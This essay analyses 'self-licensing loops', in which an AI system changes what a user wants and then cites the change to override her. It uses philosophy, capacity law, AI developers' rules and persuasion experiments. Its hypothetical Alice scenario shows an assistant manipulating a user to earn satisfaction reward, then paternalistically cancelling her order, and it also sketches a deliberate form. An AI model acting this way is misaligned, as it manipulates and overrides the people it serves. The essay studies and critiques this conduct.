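# Self-licensing loops: when an AI system changes what a person wants and then cites the change as grounds to override them

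## What is a self-licensing loop?

In a self-licensing loop, an AI system changes what a person wants, and then the system or the company running it cites the change as grounds to override that person. The name is descriptive and no established literature uses it, so any account of the loop has to draw on research on how preferences change, the philosophy of paternalism, law, and work on the incentives that training gives AI systems.

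*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example that contains most of the elements of a self-licensing loop. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food, which raises the question of whether it should follow her earlier or later wishes. In the paper's more complicated version, training rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her until she stops worrying and helps her eat badly, and she ends up content with the arrangement.

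The story could also end differently. For six weeks, whenever Alice worries about her blood pressure, the assistant tells her that one meal makes no difference and that worry is bad for her too. One Friday she orders a burger, and this time the assistant cancels the order. It explains that her wish reflects a lapse in judgement about her health, that such wishes aren't her real ones, and that it acted for her own good. All of that could be true, but the assistant doesn't mention that the lapse came from its own reassurances.

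### The four steps

The altered story breaks down like this:

1. Influence. The system's behaviour makes a person's preferences different from what they would otherwise have been. Six weeks of soothing do this to Alice.
2. Classification. The system or its operator judges the new preference defective, for example because it is uninformed or "not really hers".
3. Licence. A rule permits an override whenever a preference has that defect. Alice's assistant works under a rule that lets it set aside food requests made in poor judgement.
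4. Override. The system or its operator acts against the person's present stated choice, or removes the option they chose, on the ground that the choice should not count. The burger never arrives.

Classifying a person as vulnerable does not in itself give anyone permission to override her. A doctor can think a patient's choice foolish and still have no right to act on that opinion. In practice, though, the classification tends to be treated as permission. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, object to rules that sort chatbot users into vulnerable groups partly for this reason. They write that the label "licenses paternalism", because once an operator has classified someone as fragile, her own account of what she needs stops carrying weight. They also use an older term from bioethics, "pathogenic vulnerability", for vulnerability that protective measures themselves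 create or make worse. Their examples include a system designed to comfort people that in practice deepens their dependence. Together, the two ideas describe most of a self-licensing loop, in which the system makes a user dependent, she is labelled vulnerable because of that dependence, and the label is then treated as permission to override her.

Licences of this kind are a current topic in AI design. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on building AI that supports human flourishing, discusses when a system might resist a user's stated preferences for her longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good.

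The sequence is a loop because one override can lead to another. Cancelling Alice's order makes her depend a little more on the assistant for her dinner. If she gets angry, the assistant can cite her anger as further evidence of poor judgement.

In psychology, "moral self-licensing" means something different. People allow themselves to do something bad after doing something good, as the encyclopedia entry *Licensing effect* explains. In one well-known experiment, people who had shopped in a green online store went on to share less money in a game. The effect is unreliable. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found a standardised effect of 0.65 when someone was watching and 0.13 when nobody was. The unwatched effect disappeared after they corrected for publication bias. Moral self-licensing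 doesn't describe Alice's case, because her assistant's excuse is a change it made in someone else, not moral credit it has earned.

### Preferences, and what to compare them with

A preference, in the simplest sense, is a ranking. For example, Alice would rather have the burger than the salad. Much AI research treats such rankings as fixed and assumes that people reveal them when they choose. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects much evidence against this view from psychology and economics. It argues that preferences come in layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and commitments about identity up to abstract values. It also argues that preferences change over time, and that people partly build them as they act and use tools.

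"The assistant changed what Alice wants" could mean several things. She may no longer care about her blood pressure. She may care as much as ever, but the soothing removed a restraint on a craving she always had. Or her wants may be unchanged, and she now has a false belief about burgers. Carroll and colleagues include all of these in a person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens. Kanwal and Tran track beliefs separately. This matters for an override because, if the soothing only misinformed Alice, the obvious remedy is to tell her the truth without cancelling anything.

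A change also needs a baseline, meaning the state against which someone measures it. One candidate is the person's earlier state: Alice in January. Another is what she would have wanted by now without the system. Carroll and colleagues take the second. They imagine an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing, and they say that a policy π influences a person if

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

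Here ξ is the series of cognitive states the person passes through, P is the probability of each possible series, and π_noop is the inaction policy. The system has influenced the person if the two distributions differ. So if Alice would have relaxed about food anyway, the system has not influenced her, however much she has changed since January.

The earlier-state baseline is easier to observe, but it counts ordinary drift as influence, and such drift is common. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, even though no assistant was trying to persuade them.

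The counterfactual baseline avoids this problem, but nobody can observe how the six weeks would have gone if the assistant had done nothing. It's also unclear what "doing nothing" means for an assistant Alice talks to every day. It could mean that the assistant falls silent, or that she uses a rival product or a cookbook instead. Carroll and colleagues admit that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice, and they defend it mainly as a theoretical tool.

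The kidney study also shows how much freedom a system has in classifying a change. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. That could be fatigue, in which case Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should arguably ignore the change. It could also be people working out what they really care about, in which case the system should follow it. The choices look the same either way, and they conclude that the reason for a change is hard to infer for any one person, even from repeated choices over time. An assistant with only Alice's order history is in the same position, so it can call her new wish a lapse or a change of heart without contradicting the data.

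The suspect preference that philosophers discuss most is the adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting to limited or bad options. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter from a book first published in 1983, Elster (2016) takes the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Alice's wish for a burger isn't adaptive in Elster's sense, because she could still order the salad. But her assistant could produce an adaptive preference. If it refused to book restaurants for a year, she might start to say she never much liked eating out.

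Other theories also test whether the preference harms the person, and any such test can give the wrong result. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns warns against seeing adaptive preferences where there are none. Robeyns draws on the philosopher Serene Khader, who describes several mistakes observers can make, including misreading a trade-off that someone is making between different parts of her wellbeing. For example, Alice might know the risk and still think the burger is worth it.

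### Taking a step away

All four steps have to be present. Take one out and what remains may still be bad, but it is a different problem.

If an AI system overrides a person without first influencing what they want, the override is ordinary paternalism. On the standard analysis, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because it believes this will be good for her. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper about AI agents with a duty to put the user's interests first, considers a user who asks such an agent for tips on the best vape. The agent might plausibly refuse for the sake of the user's health. Refusing would be a mild override, since the user can look elsewhere, and the paper itself says the agent should be an adviser rather than a moral authority. But the agent did not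 cause the desire to vape, so the dispute is only about whether it may put health ahead of the request.

Alice did consent once, when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests. If it had cancelled the burger solely because of that instruction, it would have been keeping its word to her. Whether it should keep its word after spending six weeks undermining her resolve is a hard question about promises. In the loop, the assistant instead justifies overriding her by claiming that her present judgement is defective. That justification applies to far more than her instruction did. It could cover the restaurant she picks for her birthday, or what she buys for her guests.

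Influence without an override is persuasion or manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that writers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. In one of the ten tactics it lists, a man called Irving makes a woman called Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice. This is about as close to a loop as influence alone can get, because a system is likely to cite unreliable judgement as its licence to override someone. But Irving only advises, and Tonya makes the decision. A loop also doesn't need manipulation. Even if the assistant's soothing were sincere in tone, accurate in every detail and good for Alice's nerves, the cancelled order would raise the same complaint.

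Removing the classification or the licence also breaks the loop, though less dramatically. If the assistant cancels the burger without judging Alice's wish, say because the restaurant isn't a commercial partner, it has taken her choice away but can't justify this by pointing to a defect in what she wants. If it judges her wish defective but no rule lets it act on that judgement, it can tell her what it thinks and place the order. If it cancels anyway, the operator has a malfunction to fix. A completed loop is harder to spot because anyone who checks the cancellation will find a system following its rules.

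The reverse error is for the system to count the shifted preference as approval. The original version of Alice's story ends with her endorsing what the assistant did. By her final standards it has served her well, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that the earlier Alice might find the outcome horrifying. *Sour grapes* contains the classic form of this objection. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, a utilitarian sees no loss in keeping them from him, but he thinks so only because he expects never to get them, so his opinion can hardly justify the exclusion. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that satisfying a preference the system induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment the person endorses on reflection and can still revise.

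The reverse error gives the new preference too much authority, while the loop gives it too little. A company that can pick between the two after the fact can accept a customer's changed preference as her own choice when she wants what it is selling, and dismiss it on the grounds that she isn't herself when she wants something inconvenient.

### Who, if anyone, intends it

In the deliberate form, the system changes the person in order to gain the licence to override them. For example, Alice's assistant might do better on some objective when it controls her shopping, and soothe her because she loses her say if she becomes careless. This is demanding, because the system has to represent that rule, predict what will trigger it, and steer her there. The override is also a different kind of wrong from paternalism. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analysis, a paternalist interferes with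 someone only because she believes it will help them, whereas this assistant uses Alice's welfare as a pretext.

In the incidental form, the loop arises without a plan. The change in what the person wants is a side effect of training or design, and the licence to override them comes from somewhere else, perhaps from a safety rule that someone wrote in good faith. The assistant in the original story soothes Alice because it scores better when users are satisfied. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same pressure in recommender systems, which can gain an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. This pressure explains the influence but not the later steps, and it doesn't show whether a system would ever gain from overriding the people it has changed.

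In the institutional form, different parts of one company perform the steps. A product team makes the assistant warmer because users like it. A safety team trains a classifier to flag requests that look like poor judgement about health, the legal department writes the rule about flagged requests, and an ordering service applies it. Even the influence may have more than one source. Kanwal and Tran separate the actions an AI system learns to take from the structure of the interaction. Designers and institutions decide that structure, such as how the product frames options or asks for input. The safety team never read the six weeks of soothing messages and the product team never heard about the burger, so each team could defend its own part in cancelling Alice's order.

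## On what grounds may a person's present preferences be set aside?

Alice's assistant may set aside food requests she makes in poor judgement, so somebody has to decide what poor judgement is. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for when a preference should count for less. Some concern how a person came to want something, and others concern what she wants or her state when she decides. Most of the people who devised these tests weren't trying to license overrides. Elster was attacking utilitarianism, and the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader were asking what governments and aid workers owe to people in poverty. A test licenses overrides only when someone is permitted to override preferences that fail it. If whoever has that permission can also influence the person, it matters whether the influence can create the facts the test depends on.

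### How the preference came about

Elster objects to the fox's preference because a process the fox was unaware of turned him against the grapes. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to want what she can get. He doesn't object, for example, to a woman who moves to a quiet town and works at enjoying the quiet.

He offers a condition that autonomous wants should meet. Write x P₁ y if a person strictly prefers x to y when she has one set of options, and use P₂ for her preferences when she has a different set. Then there should be no x and y for which

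x P₁ y and y P₂ x

Under Elster's condition, a person may become indifferent between two things when her options change, but her ranking of them shouldn't flip. Suppose Alice prefers eating out to cooking while her assistant books restaurants for her, and prefers cooking after it has refused to book any for a year. Her ranking has flipped, so the new preference looks adaptive. But perhaps she spent the year learning to cook well. Elster accepts preferences that come from learning and experience, so anyone applying the condition also has to know why her preference changed.

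Theories of autonomy ask more generally whether a desire is the person's own. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt answers by looking at how a person's desires fit together now. Roughly, a desire is her own if she wants it to move her to act. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a well-known problem for this view. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard, and her colleague Beth is just as talented but less driven. Their dean hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now endorses her drive as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers, so a test that looks only at how their present desires fit together gives the same result for both, though most readers think something has gone wrong in Beth's case.

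John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) therefore defines autonomy by how a person's desires developed. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. Her reflection also has to be free of self-deception and of influences that stop her thinking clearly. If someone had shown Alice in January a transcript of the next six weeks, she might well have objected. In that case her wish for a burger fails Christman's test.

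Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed judging whether a value change is legitimate by how far the person determined the process herself and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Finley starts to love jazz after a recommender system keeps serving videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She leaves Finley's case open because nobody coerced Finley, but the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations and the platform may have weakened Finley's ability to stop and reflect.

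Alice's case is closest to Finley's. She could have closed the app on any day of the six weeks, but she had asked for help with eating better, and it's hard to redirect a process you don't know is under way. A process can also meet one part of Ammann's criterion and fail the other. Someone may freely choose a strict rehabilitation clinic because she won't be able to leave halfway through, and it seems wrong to call her recovery illegitimate. Ammann presents the criterion as a starting point and says that self-determination alone doesn't settle every case.

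All of these historical tests have the same weakness in a self-licensing loop, because the system's own conduct is part of the history. If the assistant manipulates Alice without her noticing, her new preference fails both Christman's test and Ammann's, and the assistant can correctly report that the wish isn't fully hers. The grounds for setting her wish aside also get stronger as the influence gets worse. An assistant that openly argues for burgers and tells Alice to make up her own mind gains no such grounds, because her preference still passes the tests.

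Knowing that the process was bad also doesn't settle what to do next. The assistant could show Alice what it had been telling her and ask whether she still wants the burger. That would give her back some of the control Ammann cares about, whereas cancelling the order would take away more of it. David Enoch's work on consent and injustice bears on the further question of whether the party that corrupted a preference may rely on that corruption.

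### What the preference is for

Nussbaum's test puts less weight on a preference's history. *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. She was paid less than the men and had no prospect of promotion, but she didn't protest because she saw no other way for things to be. Nussbaum doesn't think Jayamma's acceptance makes the arrangement acceptable. Her standard is a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. When a preference conflicts with having one of these capabilities, it loses its authority as a guide to what society should provide.

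The list gives only limited support for overrides. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, and Nussbaum wants governments to secure the opportunity and mostly leave its use to the person. Someone with plenty of food may choose to fast. Bodily health is therefore a reason to make sure that Alice can afford a salad, see a doctor and get accurate information about her blood pressure, but not a reason for an assistant to cancel her burger, which would take an option away from her.

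Khader judges preferences by both their content and their history. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), a person's preference is suspect if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing, and we would expect her to give it up in better conditions. Khader treats a suspect preference as a reason to start talking with the person about what she wants and why, and doesn't conclude that anyone may overrule her.

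These tests depend on facts that are harder for a system to bring about. Soothing Alice can make her want a burger, but one burger doesn't seriously conflict with bodily health. The assistant would have to steer her into wanting something that damages her badly, perhaps giving up her blood pressure tablets, and she, her doctor or her family might notice. The assistant also can't change what is on the list.

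But whoever applies the list has a lot of freedom. "Bodily health" could cover only the tablets, or a year of burgers, or tonight's dinner. Khader's last condition requires predicting what Alice would want in better circumstances, and an assistant that is trying to cancel the order can make that prediction itself. So a system that can't easily change the facts can still interpret them in a way that supports its aim.

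### Nearly every preference adapts to something

The standard objection to the idea of adaptive preferences is that it covers too much. People want careers that exist, fall in love with people they have met and lose interest in sports they are bad at. If adjusting to one's options makes a preference defective, hardly anyone has sound preferences. Nussbaum raises a version of this objection against Elster. She observes that children may want to fly like birds but drop the wish after a while, and are probably better off for it. She uses her list of capabilities to separate the adaptations that matter from those that don't.

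Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) goes further. It argues that many preferences that philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. On this view, if someone couldn't get into medical school, became a nurse and on reflection is glad of it, she has as much reason to pursue nursing as anyone, regardless of how she came to want it.

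In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), H. E. Baber denies that the deprived women in Nussbaum's examples prefer their conditions to better ones. In Baber's view, they are choosing the best of what they can get, and they are badly off because they would choose something else if they had the option and knew about it. Baber also argues that when people do acquire a taste for conditions that outsiders think bad, satisfying that taste typically makes them better off.

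An obvious objection to Bruckner is that appraisals adapt too. Beth endorses the values her brainwashers gave her, and Alice is content with her assistant at the end of the original story. A defender of Bruckner could require reflection with full information and no interference, but that would make the test partly historical again. Against Baber, one can object that some people still defend their situation after learning about the alternatives, and that it's hard to say what a person "would choose" when her upbringing has shaped the standard by which she'd choose. Khader's definition avoids much of the objection because it is narrow. It excludes ordinary adjustments, such as giving up on flying, because they don't conflict with basic flourishing.

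I think Baber's point is the more damaging one for a self-licensing loop.

Much of what looks like a defect in a person's wants may reflect the options she has, and an assistant that controls bookings, orders and search results controls many of those options. The overgeneralization objection also matters in practice, because if a company's rule allows an assistant to discount adaptive preferences without any further test, nearly every preference qualifies and the company chooses which ones to discount.

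### The state of the person

Doctors and courts mostly assess a person's ability to decide rather than judge her preferences. In a 1988 article that shaped American practice, Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso described four abilities: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating what it means for one's own situation, and reasoning about the options. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice.

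The Act also requires assessors to presume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and to take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't. An unwise decision doesn't on its own show that she lacks capacity. Alice would pass easily, because she knows what a burger is and knows about her blood pressure, and wanting the burger anyway is at most unwise.

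A person can lose legal capacity because of something that happens to them, and the loss may be temporary. In *Re MB* (1997), decided before the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the English Court of Appeal held that panic had left a pregnant woman temporarily unable to decide about her treatment. She had agreed to a caesarean but refused the anaesthetic because she was afraid of needles. Nobody had frightened her to make her lose capacity, but the case shows that acute fear can remove a person's legal authority over a decision, and an AI system that talks to someone all day could cause such fear.

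It can also work less visibly, by withholding a fact and then observing that she doesn't understand the situation, or by giving her more detail than she can weigh. If it handles her money for two years, she may struggle to explain her own pension. This dependence probably wouldn't satisfy the Act, which requires an impairment of the mind or brain. But it could easily satisfy a product's classifier for "users who need extra support", which comes with no presumption of capacity and no duty to help her decide first.

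AI systems that learn from people's choices can contain a crude version of the same test. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a common model of imperfect choice, called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

In the model, the probability that a person makes choice c rises with its expected value to her, E[U(c)]. The parameter β represents her assumed rationality. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected value.

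β determines how much Alice's order counts as evidence of what she wants. Suppose the assistant starts with odds of 4 to 1 that she prefers salad, and assumes that whichever meal she prefers is worth one unit more to her. When she orders the burger, the odds that she prefers it go up by a factor of e^β. If β is 2, the factor is about 7.4, and the assistant should now put the chance that she prefers the burger at 65%. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and the same order raises the chance only from 20% to 22%, so the assistant treats it almost entirely as noise.

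A system could lower β by confusing her, or a designer could assume a low value. We can't tell from her choices who is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even favouring simple explanations doesn't rule out some absurd ones, such as the hypothesis that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible.

### Which tests a system can meet through its own conduct

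The table shows what a system would have to do to create the facts that count against a preference, and what would make this difficult.

| Test | What counts against the preference | How a system could bring it about | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: faulty cause | Her ranking flips with her options, through a process she didn't notice | Withdraw an option and wait | Learning can produce the same reversal |
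| Christman: personal history | She resisted the process, or would have if she had attended to it | Influence her covertly | Very little, since covert influence is itself the defect |
| Ammann: direction and correction | She couldn't steer or stop the change | Hide the process or make it hard to leave | She finds out while she can still stop |
| Frankfurt and Bruckner: her own endorsement | She disowns the desire on reflection | Make her ashamed of wanting it | She may keep endorsing it |
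| Nussbaum: central capabilities | It conflicts with a good on the list | Steer her towards serious harm | The harm has to be real, though the judge decides how broadly to read the list |
| Khader: basic flourishing | It is harmful, formed in bad conditions, and likely to change in better ones | Worsen her conditions and steer her towards harm | All three conditions must hold, though the last is a prediction |
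| Legal capacity | She can't understand, retain, weigh or communicate | Frighten, confuse or mislead her | The presumption of capacity and the duty to help her decide |

An AI system that changes a person's preferences can most easily meet a test of history, because its own influence is the defect in how those preferences formed. Tests of capacity are harder to meet, and a court or doctor may look for the cause of the impairment. Tests of content are the hardest to meet by changing the person, but the judge has more room to interpret them. A rule that requires both a bad history and serious harm would be harder to exploit than a rule that requires either, but it would also protect fewer people from preferences that are hurting them.

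### The licences that today's assistants hold

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) discuss a robot that won't fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. They argue that the owner should be able to overrule this kind of refusal, or one that protects only the owner's safety, but not one that protects bystanders, who haven't accepted the risk.

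If the owner has the last word, a loop can't be completed. But under the proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues, the owner must show that they have the authority to overrule the robot and must accept liability. If the robot's refusal rests on ethical or social norms, the owner must also go through a structured dialogue with it first. In a loop, that dialogue would give a machine that had already spent weeks changing the owner's mind another chance to influence them.

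OpenAI's Model Spec, the written rules for its models, took its current form on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Two of the spec's five values bear directly on overriding a person's preferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those a model's actions affect.

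Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on paternalism from the Spec, which warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its forecast of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Under this rule, Alice's assistant could remind her about her blood pressure and ask whether she is sure, but it couldn't cancel the burger on the ground that she really wanted something else.

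OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to allow the use of its models for targeted or scaled manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged in the new version. The wording covers what people use the models for, so it applies more clearly to a propaganda campaign than to an assistant that gradually starts soothing users because soothed users give it higher ratings.

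Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. It covers the general-access models but not every specialised one. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, and the difference shows in its treatment of wellbeing. Under the January 2026 text, Claude should weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should generally err on the side of her autonomy, so it would normally order the burger.

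The constitution also addresses the influence step more directly. It tells Claude not to foster reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest, and describes acceptable reliance as the kind the person would endorse on reflection. It rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses someone's rational agency, and it treats influence as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or the person would be upset to learn about it. Six weeks of reassurance to keep Alice satisfied would probably fit that description. The endorsement standard protects her less because, by the end of the six weeks, the assistant has partly shaped her reflections, which is also a problem for Bruckner's theory.

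Both companies concede that their models don't always follow their written rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, cites as an example the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's rules prohibited it.

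As written, neither developer's rules give its assistant general permission to override adults for their own good. Narrower permission can come from others, because OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within its boundaries and lets users direct the model within those constraints. A company selling a diet app, for example, could write its own rule about requests that look like lapses. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes guidance that a user authorises to help her act on her own higher goals from goals that someone else defines or enforces on her behalf. Alice's instruction in January authorised guidance of the first kind. But the record would look the same if an assistant had talked her into giving that instruction.

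The rules on manipulation limit how an assistant may change a person, and the rules on autonomy govern how it should treat what she asks for. None of the passages described here covers what an assistant should do with a preference that its own earlier messages produced. The Model Spec's new guidance on context comes close to the problem. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should use a person's history to adjust its help, without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of her request. In Alice's case, that history includes six weeks of conversations in which the assistant told her not to worry, and her replies would appear in its memory as evidence of what she wants.

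## Do AI systems change what people want, and can a change be traced to them?

Alice's story is made up, and it assumes that her assistant changes what she wants. Testing whether real assistants do this takes experiments, and researchers ran several large ones in 2025 and 2026. Some measured what people believe or which policies they support. Others measured what people chose, or how attached they became to the AI system. Evidence for one of these effects isn't automatically evidence for another.

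### Beliefs and attitudes

The evidence is strongest for attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers.

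Between five and ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated their policies again. In this group, the AI systems had originally shifted agreement by 12.9 points relative to the neutral chat, and 1.9 points of that shift remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. So some of a short conversation's effect can last for months, but most of it fades within a year. Neither experiment tested an assistant that repeats its message for six weeks, as Alice's did.

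The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they made more factual claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed them down and shortened their messages to match the debaters, they made about 12 and their advantage disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. Someone who changes her mind this way may therefore end up with the kind of uninformed preference that a licence lets a system set aside.

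Moral judgements may change too, although the evidence is thinner. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings, and others with a neutral one. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though that comparison included only 26 people. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed.

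The design has a weakness, however. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer twice, so the chatbot was pushing ratings in the direction they tend to drift anyway. The neutral conversations covered a mixture of high and low ratings, so the drift would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been more convincing. They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change between the conversation and the follow-up wasn't statistically significant in either direction.

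### Choices

A person's choices reflect what she wants more closely than her opinions about policy do. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about the rate expected by chance. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

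Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion group reported noticing any bias. Warning people in advance and labelling the sponsored books reduced the share who chose one to 55.5%, which wasn't a significant drop.

Salvi and colleagues let everyone exchange their book for a dollar, which helps show whether the chatbot changed what these people wanted or only what they clicked on. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. If the chatbot had merely worn people down, we would expect them to take the dollar more often than people in the other groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, so most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it.

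I would call this creating a preference more than reversing one. Few participants can have had firm views about the books on offer, whereas Alice had told her assistant what she thought about burgers. The experiment also didn't check whether participants' tastes in books were different a month later.

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The researchers detected neither effect when they offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, so the conversations apparently raised that one gift without making people more generous.

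*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the worry about flattering assistants. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included dividing money with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after chatting with an ordinary AI model, or after chatting with a version prompted to be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree.

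The ordinary model was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet after chatting with it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than people who decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened in one. With the extra-sycophantic version, people ended up about as far apart as if they hadn't chatted. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

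Their explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions things people hadn't thought of. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting with the ordinary model made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. This is good evidence that agreeable AI advice doesn't generally entrench people in their first inclination.

But the result isn't evidence that AI advice has no influence on people. An assistant that talks Alice out of a burger has influenced her as much as one that talks her into it. The experiment also measured decisions right after a single conversation, mostly about problems the participants had just encountered, so it doesn't show what weeks of reassurance about a personal worry would do.

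### Attachment

The clearest evidence that repeated use can change what people want concerns their desire for AI company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers created the versions with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity whose strength they could vary. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

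On scales from 0 to 100, people with the warmer versions reported about 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended than people with the colder ones. They were also 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future by the end of the month (confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), after the researchers adjusted for how keen they had been at the start. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warm versions brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health.

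In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation each. A month later, the warmth of the version they had talked to made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship. The effect seems to require repeated conversations, which fits Alice's six weeks better than the persuasion experiments do. But the effect is modest, and the researchers measured it at the end of the month of use, so nobody knows how long it lasts.

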